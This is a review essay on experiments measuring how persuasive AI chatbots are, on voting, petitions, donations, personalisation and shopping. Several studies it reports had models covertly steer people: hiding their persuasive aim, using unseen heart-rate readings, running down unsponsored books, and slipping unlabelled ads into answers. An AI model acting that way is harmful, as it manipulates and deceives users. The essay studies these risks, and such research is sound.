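*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in three countries. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support moved by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*. Vargiu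 and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. When Lin and colleagues tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, perhaps because fewer voters had made up their minds.

Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. This gap is larger than the effect of one conversation because the two models pushed people in opposite directions. Among those who talked to the pro-Harris model, the share choosing Harris was 2.1 points higher after the conversation than before. The gap between groups who had talked to opposing models was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 points in Poland.

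Using facts also made the model more persuasive, at least in Canada. When it argued for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, the share of people who would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

All of these are stated intentions, not votes. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them wary, or encouraged some to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

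Comparing these effects with advertising effects from other studies is risky because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le therefore tested both in one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30- to 60-second campaign video, talk to one of four chatbots or watch something unrelated. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by an average of 20.3.

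The researchers also planned to compare the chatbots with a video advertisement on the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank, so they used the advertisement's result from an earlier experiment. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 percentage points. The advertisement's was 9.7, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots had a larger effect on either figure, but only the immigration result is a proper randomised comparison.

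These effects are in different units from the 9.4 points in the UK study, so the much larger numbers don't necessarily mean larger effects. Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who expressed any support, so someone who moved from neutral to mild agreement counted in full. On a 0–100 scale, the same person might have moved by only 10 or 20 points.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla, Le and three co-authors found that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was no more persuasive than campaign videos on three issues. Chen and colleagues attribute chatbots' later advantage over advertisements to better models. In a second experiment, in November 2025, they had four leading models argue against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 the smallest,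 11.8 percentage points.

Their results also raise doubts about whether facts are what persuade people. They tested the UK study's instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 pp to 11.0 pp. In 4,790 conversations, named sources and numbers had no clear relationship with changes of opinion, whereas suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, were associated with larger changes. However, the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already changing their mind.

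### AI against debaters and canvassers

Comparing AI with expert human persuaders was a better test than comparing it with a one-minute video, because the experts could hold conversations too. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies for a median of 14 minutes.

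The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. They found talented amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on opinions, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

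| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. No individual, including the world champions, had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

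The speed and length of the AI's messages seem to explain its lead over the coached debaters. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The conversations had as many turns as before, but the number of factual claims in each fell from about 37 to 12.

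Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. The gap was only about half as large for how enjoyable it was and whether they felt understood. Across the 13 groups of humans and AI models in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

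However, the restriction made messages shorter, replies slower and claims fewer all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. A stream of long messages might also work by leaving people little time to think of objections. The chat window prevented the humans from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Campaign workers normally have scripts to paste from, so they might do somewhat better than these results suggest.

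The AI's lead over humans was also much smaller when the researchers followed up five to ten months after the conversations. Among the people who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked about the charity with an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. It raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher than with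 the canvassers.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

### Signatures on real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on a wider range of actions, with 14,779 UK adults. The AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, without revealing this aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

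The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 percentage points in the second, which used newer models and strategies designed to prompt action.

Effects on money and effort were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an extra 8 pence, or 4.9%, of their bonus on average. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, but the conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this increase depended on a single petition, about child poverty. However, participants were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the organisation when they could switch it to another charity.

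The control group talked to an AI about neutral subjects such as recycling, but they also rated a petition beforehand and had the chance to sign it afterwards. Learning about the petition or being asked to sign it therefore doesn't explain the increase in signing. The increase does include the effect of hearing any argument for the petition, which a leaflet or canvasser might also have supplied. The researchers didn't include a group that received the arguments in another form, but they compared their results with published experiments on petitions, including some on face-to-face canvassing. The effects in their own study were similar and often larger, though the published experiments differed a great deal from one another.

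### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

The petition conversations also made people more favourable to the petitions, so on average they changed both opinions and actions. Surprisingly, the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

The researchers used a correlation coefficient, r, to measure whether the versions with the largest effects on opinion also had the largest effects on signing. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. A value close to 1 means they did, and a value close to 0 means there was no such pattern. In the first experiment, r was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

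Information seems to be part of the reason. Opinions changed more where participants said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but the correlations for signing were slightly negative. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small agreements to a firm pledge raised it by 20.6. A model that could choose freely among all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

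Hackenburg and colleagues explain this with political scientists' distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. Someone who has objected to facial recognition for years without acting on it will hardly change their opinion when given more facts, but a well-timed request may get them to sign a petition. Someone who has never thought about the subject may find the facts convincing and still not care enough to give a campaign their email address. In line with this, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did.

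The American election experiment also fits this account. Lin and colleagues found that talking to a model that favoured participants' own candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters. Talking to a model that favoured the opponent had no clear effect on likelihood of voting, but candidate preferences changed mostly among people in this group. The pattern was weaker in Canada, where the conversations had no clear overall effect on supporters' likelihood of voting, and in Poland, where they had a clear effect among supporters of only one of the two candidates.

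### How well the explanation holds up

The two correlations are weak evidence by themselves because they rest on so few conditions. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Both ranges include zero as well as fairly strong correlations.

Chance differences between groups make a true relationship harder to detect. Each strategy in the second experiment had about 1,000 participants, so two equally good strategies could easily differ by two or three percentage points in signing. The eight results ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. If the strategies were almost equally good at producing signatures, there would be little variation for opinions to predict, and r would be low even if people's opinions were closely linked to their actions.

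The result for the information strategy is more convincing because the strategy came at opposite ends of the two rankings, and the researchers had decided in advance to test whether information affected opinions and actions differently. But Chen and colleagues' comparison shows that the same instruction can improve one model's results and worsen another's, so the ranking might change with other models.

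Existing supporters may also have signed more for a simpler reason. Signing requires a certain level of support. A small increase in support could take a sympathetic person past that level, while a much larger increase could leave an opponent well short of it. The same arguments could therefore change opinions most in some people and actions most in others. This would explain who signed, but not why facts were relatively ineffective.

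These doubts don't affect the increase in signing, which was large and appeared in both experiments. It is less clear how far the result applies outside them, because the researchers paid people to hold the conversation. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, four in ten of the participants whose chatbot was meant to argue about a policy never saw it mention that policy. Because all eight petition strategies worked fairly well, Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to talk to the chatbot is a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

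The actions also required little sacrifice. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the donations came out of small bonuses that participants had just received. Getting vaccinated or changing one's diet takes more effort, and the researchers say that their results may not extend to such decisions. The clicking task gives some reason for caution because it was the most tedious action and had the least reliable effect.

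### Manipulation, beliefs and behaviour

Akbulut and colleagues set a harder test in one respect, because they compared their chatbots with slanted information cards rather than with a chat about recycling. The results differed considerably between public policy, finance and health.

On public policy, talking to the AI changed more people's beliefs than reading the cards did. It did not clearly increase donations, but it made more people willing to sign a petition for the AI's side. The researchers offered each participant a petition that matched their final opinion, so people who still disagreed with the AI never saw the petition for its side. More people may therefore have signed that petition simply because more of them ended up agreeing with the AI, even if the conversation did not make them more willing to act on their opinions.

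The effects were strongest in finance. The AI changed more people's beliefs about how to divide an investment between two funds, and more of them staked bonus money on the portfolio they had chosen, but they were not clearly more likely to ask to meet a financial adviser. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people understand the technical details better than the cards did.

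In health, participants who talked to the AI were no more likely than those who read the cards to give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement or to ask for a health adviser. When the AI had no instructions to manipulate, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening the beliefs of people who were already neutral or agreed with it. The health cards contained reviews that supposedly came from a focus group, which participants may have found unusually convincing. Participants also rated the AI as more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, and the researchers think its built-in safety rules may have been partly responsible.

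Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made little difference. In the policy conversations, it changed no more beliefs and prompted no more action than giving it only the covert goal. It gave the model an advantage on some beliefs about finance and health, but not on any of the actions.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have been counterproductive. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the AI used these appeals, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers found no significant association between any of the tactics they could analyse and what people did.

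## Does knowing the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

The chatbots in most persuasion experiments have little information about the people they talk to. Commercial products often have much more, and a common fear is that they will use it to find the one argument a particular person cannot resist. Experiments on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive seem to contradict one another, partly because researchers use "personalisation" for at least four techniques, which rely on different information and might persuade people in different ways.

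### Four kinds of personalisation

The simplest technique is to put demographic facts in the model's prompt before the conversation starts, for example that the user is a 34-year-old woman with a degree who works part-time and votes Labour. The model can then argue for a four-day week by talking about part-time workers' pay instead of national productivity. This makes the model more persuasive only if different groups respond best to different arguments.

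A message can also match the reader's personality. Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, including openness (an appetite for new ideas and experiences) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). An advertiser might present a phone to a very open person as a way to explore a strange city, and to an anxious person as a way to reach family in an emergency. The phone is the same in both advertisements, so any advantage has to come from the framing. The usual theories are that people think harder about a message that seems relevant to them, and more readily trust one that seems to come from their own group.

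Memory of earlier conversations gives a chatbot information about an individual rather than a type of person. *MERIT* (2026) proposes an AI persuader that talks repeatedly to the same person over several years and keeps four records: what they have discussed, how trusting and receptive the person currently is, which strategies have worked, and what the person has already conceded. A charity's chatbot with such records could take into account that a donor ignored statistics last spring but gave £20 after a story about one family.

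A chatbot can adapt to a user during a conversation without any stored data. If the user objects that a policy costs too much, the chatbot can answer that objection. Ordinary chatbots already do this, because the model receives the whole conversation so far each time it writes a reply. Sensors in a watch or headset could add signals the user has not put into words, such as a rising heart rate.

### Demographic facts in debates and conversations

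Researchers who argue that personalisation works often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Participants had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts to choose its arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

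When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans without such data (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues also expressed this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644).

However, this comparison changes both the opponent and the opponent's access to personal data. Even without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% above those of the human debaters, though that difference could have been chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives an estimated 48.7% increase in GPT-4's odds from the personal data itself. The original article described this increase as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* (2026) attributed that result to a calculation error and reported that the increase was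 not significant (95% confidence interval −2.9% to 127.6%). Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the data fit anything from no benefit to odds more than twice as high.

A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still used the larger figure. It attributed the whole 81.2% to personalisation and cited this as evidence of a "consensus" on personalisation's "decisive role".

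The large UK study of political conversations gives a much more precise estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. One added the participant's opinion score and their written reasons for it to the prompt. Another trained models on conversations that came with nine further details about the participant, such as party affiliation, political knowledge and trust in AI. The third gave all this information to the reward model that chose between the chatbot's draft replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a fifth of the gain from telling the model to use facts and evidence. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

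Personal data could have had the same small effect in both experiments, despite the apparently contradictory results. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points would correspond to an increase of roughly 3% in the odds, which is within the range consistent with Salvi and colleagues' data. This conversion is rough because the topics and scales differ.

Argyle and colleagues tested single messages as well as conversations, in American experiments on immigration (1,862 participants) and school teaching (1,819). GPT-4 wrote some participants a generic message and others a message based on their answers to questions about characteristics such as age, religion, income, occupation and politics, with instructions not to mention these openly. Both kinds moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear difference between them. The experiments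 could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as the one in the UK study.

In the chat conditions, the model also had the participant's background, so even conversation and personal data together gave no clear advantage over the generic message.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive. Tailoring them to the reader's demographic attributes did not make them more persuasive, even when the researchers used more attributes.

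### Messages written for a type of person

Research on personality has produced more positive results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants in total. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to match the reader's psychological profile were significantly more influential than non-personalised messages.

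Teeny and Sandra Matz also wrote a letter warning against reading Hackenburg and Margetts's result as proof that AI cannot personalise effectively. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and had already suggested that their result might be a lower bound on what such models could do.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 400 people to choose between AI-written and human-written advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism. They chose the AI's advertisements 51.1% of the time, practically a tie. In a second study, the advertisements used general principles such as authority and scarcity, and 800 people chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. Both studies compared AI with human writers who were using the same approach, so the results don't show whether matching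 an advertisement to personality helps, or whether general appeals work better.

An experiment with money is a useful check, because choosing a favourite advertisement costs participants nothing. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short social media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The researchers had sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Two of the posts suited the participant's own group, two were generic, and two suited someone with opposite characteristics. In each pair, GPT-4.5 wrote one post and a person wrote the other.

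In the first study, with 658 participants, the tailored posts raised no more money than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus and the average generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Caffier and colleagues reused the AI's posts from the first study in the second, so better AI writing cannot explain the different result. Because all six charities competed for the same bonus, the experiment is poorly suited to showing whether tailoring would increase total giving.

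### Adapting to the user's body

A chatbot with access to sensors could adapt to reactions that the user never mentions. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with a virtual-reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 participants had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the model received the readings, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through, after one conversation with it and one without.

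In those first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it had the readings (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings, compared with 12 of 46 without.

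These effects are large, but it isn't clear that the readings caused them, because when the researchers switched off the sensing, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. In a preliminary test, expert judges found signs of emotional adaptation in the model's replies in 251 of 252 judgements when it had both the readings and the instructions, in 38 when it had only the instructions, and in 7 when it had only the readings. The combination clearly changed the replies, but this doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly, and Wei and colleagues don't claim that it did.

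The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the readings. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the readings. Participants may have found a more assertive chatbot more convincing, and a developer could make a chatbot more assertive without sensors. A study could separate the explanations by giving the model somebody else's heart rate.

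After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, and the remaining advantage could have been chance. Its effect on opinions showed no clear sign of a similar fall. But the announcement always came at the halfway point, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot might also have affected the later ratings.

### Why the results differ

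The table sets out the experiments that compared messages or conversations with and without information about the user.

| Study | Information used | Participants | Effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | 300 in this comparison | Odds of greater agreement up 48.7% (−2.9% to 127.6%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and up to nine other details | 76,977 in the whole study | 0.43 points out of 100 (0.22 to 0.64) |
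| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | 1,254 in this comparison | No clear difference |
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | 1,788 | Matched messages had more influence |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | 658 | No clear difference in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | 642 | 2.6 percentage points more of the bonus |
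| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | 24 | 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07) |

Some of the information may have been poor. Knowing that a man is 50 and conservative leaves a lot unknown about what he thinks of a particular policy. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also be wrong about what small demographic groups believe, and such mistakes can make a message less persuasive. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, people rated the AI's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. But poor information doesn't explain the UK result well, because in that study the model could be given participants' own reasons for their opinions.

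Strong generic arguments explain more of a chatbot's persuasiveness than knowing the user does. Suppose a council wants residents to support a bus lane, and half of them are parents and half are commuters. An argument about road safety raises support by 10 points among parents and 8 among commuters. An argument about journey times raises it by 6 points among parents and 9 among commuters. If the council gives everyone the safety argument, support rises by an average of 9 points. If it gives each group the argument that suits it best, the average is 9.5. The gain is only half a point because the safety argument already works well on both groups, and it disappears if the council puts one resident in five in the wrong group.

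In nine minutes, a chatbot can also make both arguments to everyone. This fits the UK study, in which adding facts increased persuasion much more than using personal data did. Salvi and colleagues' estimate may have been larger because their instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so the choice of argument could matter more. But the charity posts were also short, with a limit of 280 characters, and tailored posts raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies.

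A chatbot that starts without personal data still gains information about the user as they talk. Someone who opposes a policy usually explains why within a message or two, and the chatbot then has much of what a profile would have contained. The UK study therefore measured how much advance information adds to a conversation that is already adapting to the user. This adaptation can't explain why tailoring failed to improve single messages, which can't respond to the reader. But even the generic messages in Argyle and colleagues' study used one important fact about the reader, because they always argued against the opinion the reader had just given.

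The choice of outcome also matters, because a rating of how persuasive a message seems can overstate or understate its effect. The headset raised ratings of persuasiveness by 1.42 points but moved opinions by only 0.57, on scales of the same length. With the charity posts, tailoring did not improve ratings of the AI's posts in the second study, even though tailored posts as a whole raised more money.

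Sample size probably matters at least as much as any of these. An experiment with 24 people can detect only large effects, so it will either miss a small effect or exaggerate it. The UK study is the best evidence on how much demographic facts and stated opinions add to a chatbot's persuasiveness in political conversations, and it suggests that they add very little. It is weaker evidence about advertisements matched to personality, and it did not test sensors.

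### What the meta-analysis covers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The comparison was with humans, so this small difference doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade people.

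The estimates behind this average vary considerably. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the subject and whether the AI could reply to the participant together accounted for 82% of the variation, but they warn that this apparent fit may be misleading because they had only 12 estimates. The average is already dated, since it includes messages written by GPT-3 but not the contests in which AI beat elite debaters, which came after the search ended in May 2025.

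Of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, only the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues gave the AI personal data. It supplied one estimate for personalised AI, which compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so the meta-analysis contains no estimate of how much more persuasive personalisation makes the same AI.

### Memory of earlier conversations

These experiments provide the least evidence about long-term memory, the kind of personalisation closest to how people use commercial chatbots. One method in the UK study gave the model the participant's written reasons for their opinion, much as a product might retrieve a saved note, and this added less than a point. But participants had written those reasons for researchers only a few minutes earlier. A chatbot that someone has used for a year may have stored things they would never tell a stranger, and a record of which appeals have worked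 on them before.

Velez and colleagues came closer to ordinary use in their field experiment. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a document, written by their usual chatbot, that set out their instructions and preferences. Participants then used a new chatbot for four weeks before it began covertly arguing about a policy. But the chatbot could draw on these documents in every group, so the experiment can't show what the stored information added.

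The chatbot's covert arguments had a larger effect on the people who used it most during those four weeks. This is consistent with the chatbot being more persuasive when it knows more about someone, but the evidence is weak because most of the differences between subgroups could have been due to chance, and heavy users differ from light users in many other ways.

A direct test of how long-term memory affects behaviour would randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same chatbot, let it remember earlier conversations in only one group, and compare what people did some months later. None of the experiments by Salvi, Hackenburg, Argyle, Matz, Caffier, Wei, Velez and their colleagues did this or measured that effect. Velez and colleagues cite *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over time by Canfer Akbulut and others, but they cite it for the idea that familiarity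 and personalisation could increase trust.

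## Can a chatbot steer what people buy?

Knowing a person's age and politics makes a political argument little more persuasive. A shopping assistant can influence customers without knowing either, because it selects the few products they see and writes what they read about each one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured these two kinds of influence separately, in two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks.

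### Five ways to promote a book

Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 well-known Kindle books, priced from $2.99 to $10, and chose one to receive after the study. The software picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored, although no publisher had paid anything. These books were therefore no better or more popular than the rest on average, so participants who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

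One group used a conventional search page, where two of every ten results were sponsored books, listed first. Participants in the other four groups told a chatbot what they liked to read, and it showed them five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The researchers randomly assigned each of these participants to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so that the results would not depend on a single model.

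In the simplest chat version, the sponsored book came first in the row, but the chatbot gave every book its original catalogue description. In the second, the model was told to persuade participants to choose the sponsored books. The third added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled them "Sponsored". In the last, the model was told to persuade people without letting them notice.

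Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and could change that decision after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

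| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

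The position of sponsored books had little effect by itself. The search group chose them only slightly more often than chance would predict, and the 4.4-point difference between search and simple chat could also have been due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by a further 34.4 points, although the books appeared in the same order. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models within any version.

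On average, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they nearly always praised the sponsored book in superlatives or emotional language. They also linked it to the participant's stated tastes much more often. They rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false. They seem to have steered participants in large part by describing the alternatives flatly or with caveats. A shopper who wanted a thriller might read a warm paragraph about one book and learn only that another was a crime novel with a slow start.

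These negative remarks about the other books had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored one, ahead of any kind of praise. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the remarks caused the choices. But the result differs from the political experiments, in which the number of factual claims best predicted persuasion. The descriptions of sponsored books also contained less analytical language than those of other books.

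### What the labels did and what participants noticed

The researchers had predicted that the warning and labels would reduce persuasion. The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with them, but that difference could be due to chance. By the standard formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12.5 to 1.1 points. Labels may well help somewhat, but more than half of the participants who had them still chose a sponsored book. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the researchers ran the versions with labels and with hidden intent in February 2026, two weeks after finishing the first three, with new participants.

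Hiding its intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, apparently because it had to describe the other books more fairly. Even so, participants chose sponsored books 13.8 percentage points more often than when those books were simply placed in the chat.

Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias in the ordinary persuasion version, and only 14.6% did when the model hid its intent. Those who became suspicious usually identified the promoted books correctly. In the ordinary version, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

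The detection score of 35.1% with labels doesn't measure how many people saw the labels. Someone who saw a label and still thought the recommendations fair would have reported no bias and scored zero. This could explain why the score seems low even though the labels identified the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed which books were sponsored without connecting this to the way the chatbot talked about them.

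### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no clear differences between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive chatbots created real conviction. If they had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of those people should have taken the money.

That is a reasonable inference, but the same figures show that most participants cared little about the books. About two-thirds preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue averaging $7.40, and when researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash. People may be easy to steer between books they hardly want. And if someone would have taken the dollar whichever book they had chosen, their taking it doesn't show whether the chatbot left them with a worse one.

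The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can change which product people choose, but they provide no evidence that it makes people buy more. Suppose that 1,000 people use each version and 35% keep their book, whether or not it is sponsored. The shop sells 350 books either way, but about 78 of them are sponsored with search placement and about 214 with the persuasive chatbot. Publishers of sponsored books would pay a good deal for those roughly 136 extra sales, which publishers of the other books would lose.

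After the researchers explained the experiment, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points from around 35% in all three persuasive versions, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. The fall was as large among participants who had seen the labels, so it can't have come simply from learning that some books were sponsored. The researchers described the study as being about manipulation by AI, which may have put people off more than the word "Sponsored" did.

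An ebook is a cheap purchase, and the study participants had no time to regret their choice. Someone who buys an unsuitable mattress or insurance policy may not find out for months, and no one has shown that a chatbot could redirect such choices as easily. The participants had also agreed not to look up the books online, whereas a person about to spend $800 on a laptop will often read reviews elsewhere. On the other hand, the chatbots had to promote books chosen at random, while a real advertiser could target customers who were already likely to enjoy the product.

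The researchers intended to send out the ebooks but later found they couldn't, so they paid participants the retail price instead. Nobody knew this during the experiments, so it can't have affected the choices.

### Advertisements woven into answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied advertising in chatbot conversations unrelated to shopping. Their 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They asked it for things like a story, a meal plan or a cover letter, then used it freely for a few minutes.

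For some participants, the researchers added an advertising system. It identified the topic of the conversation, built a profile of the user from their messages, and picked one of ten relevant products at random. The model was then told to work the product into its answer, so someone asking for career advice might see a recommendation for a particular online course. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the other half GPT-3.5.

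Between 67% and 88% of the participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many did not recognise them as advertising. One wrote, "I couldn't really tell whether it was advertising or not". Participants who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated their chatbot more credible, helpful and relevant than any other group did, including those who saw no advertisements. Perhaps naming a particular product made the advice seem more specific.

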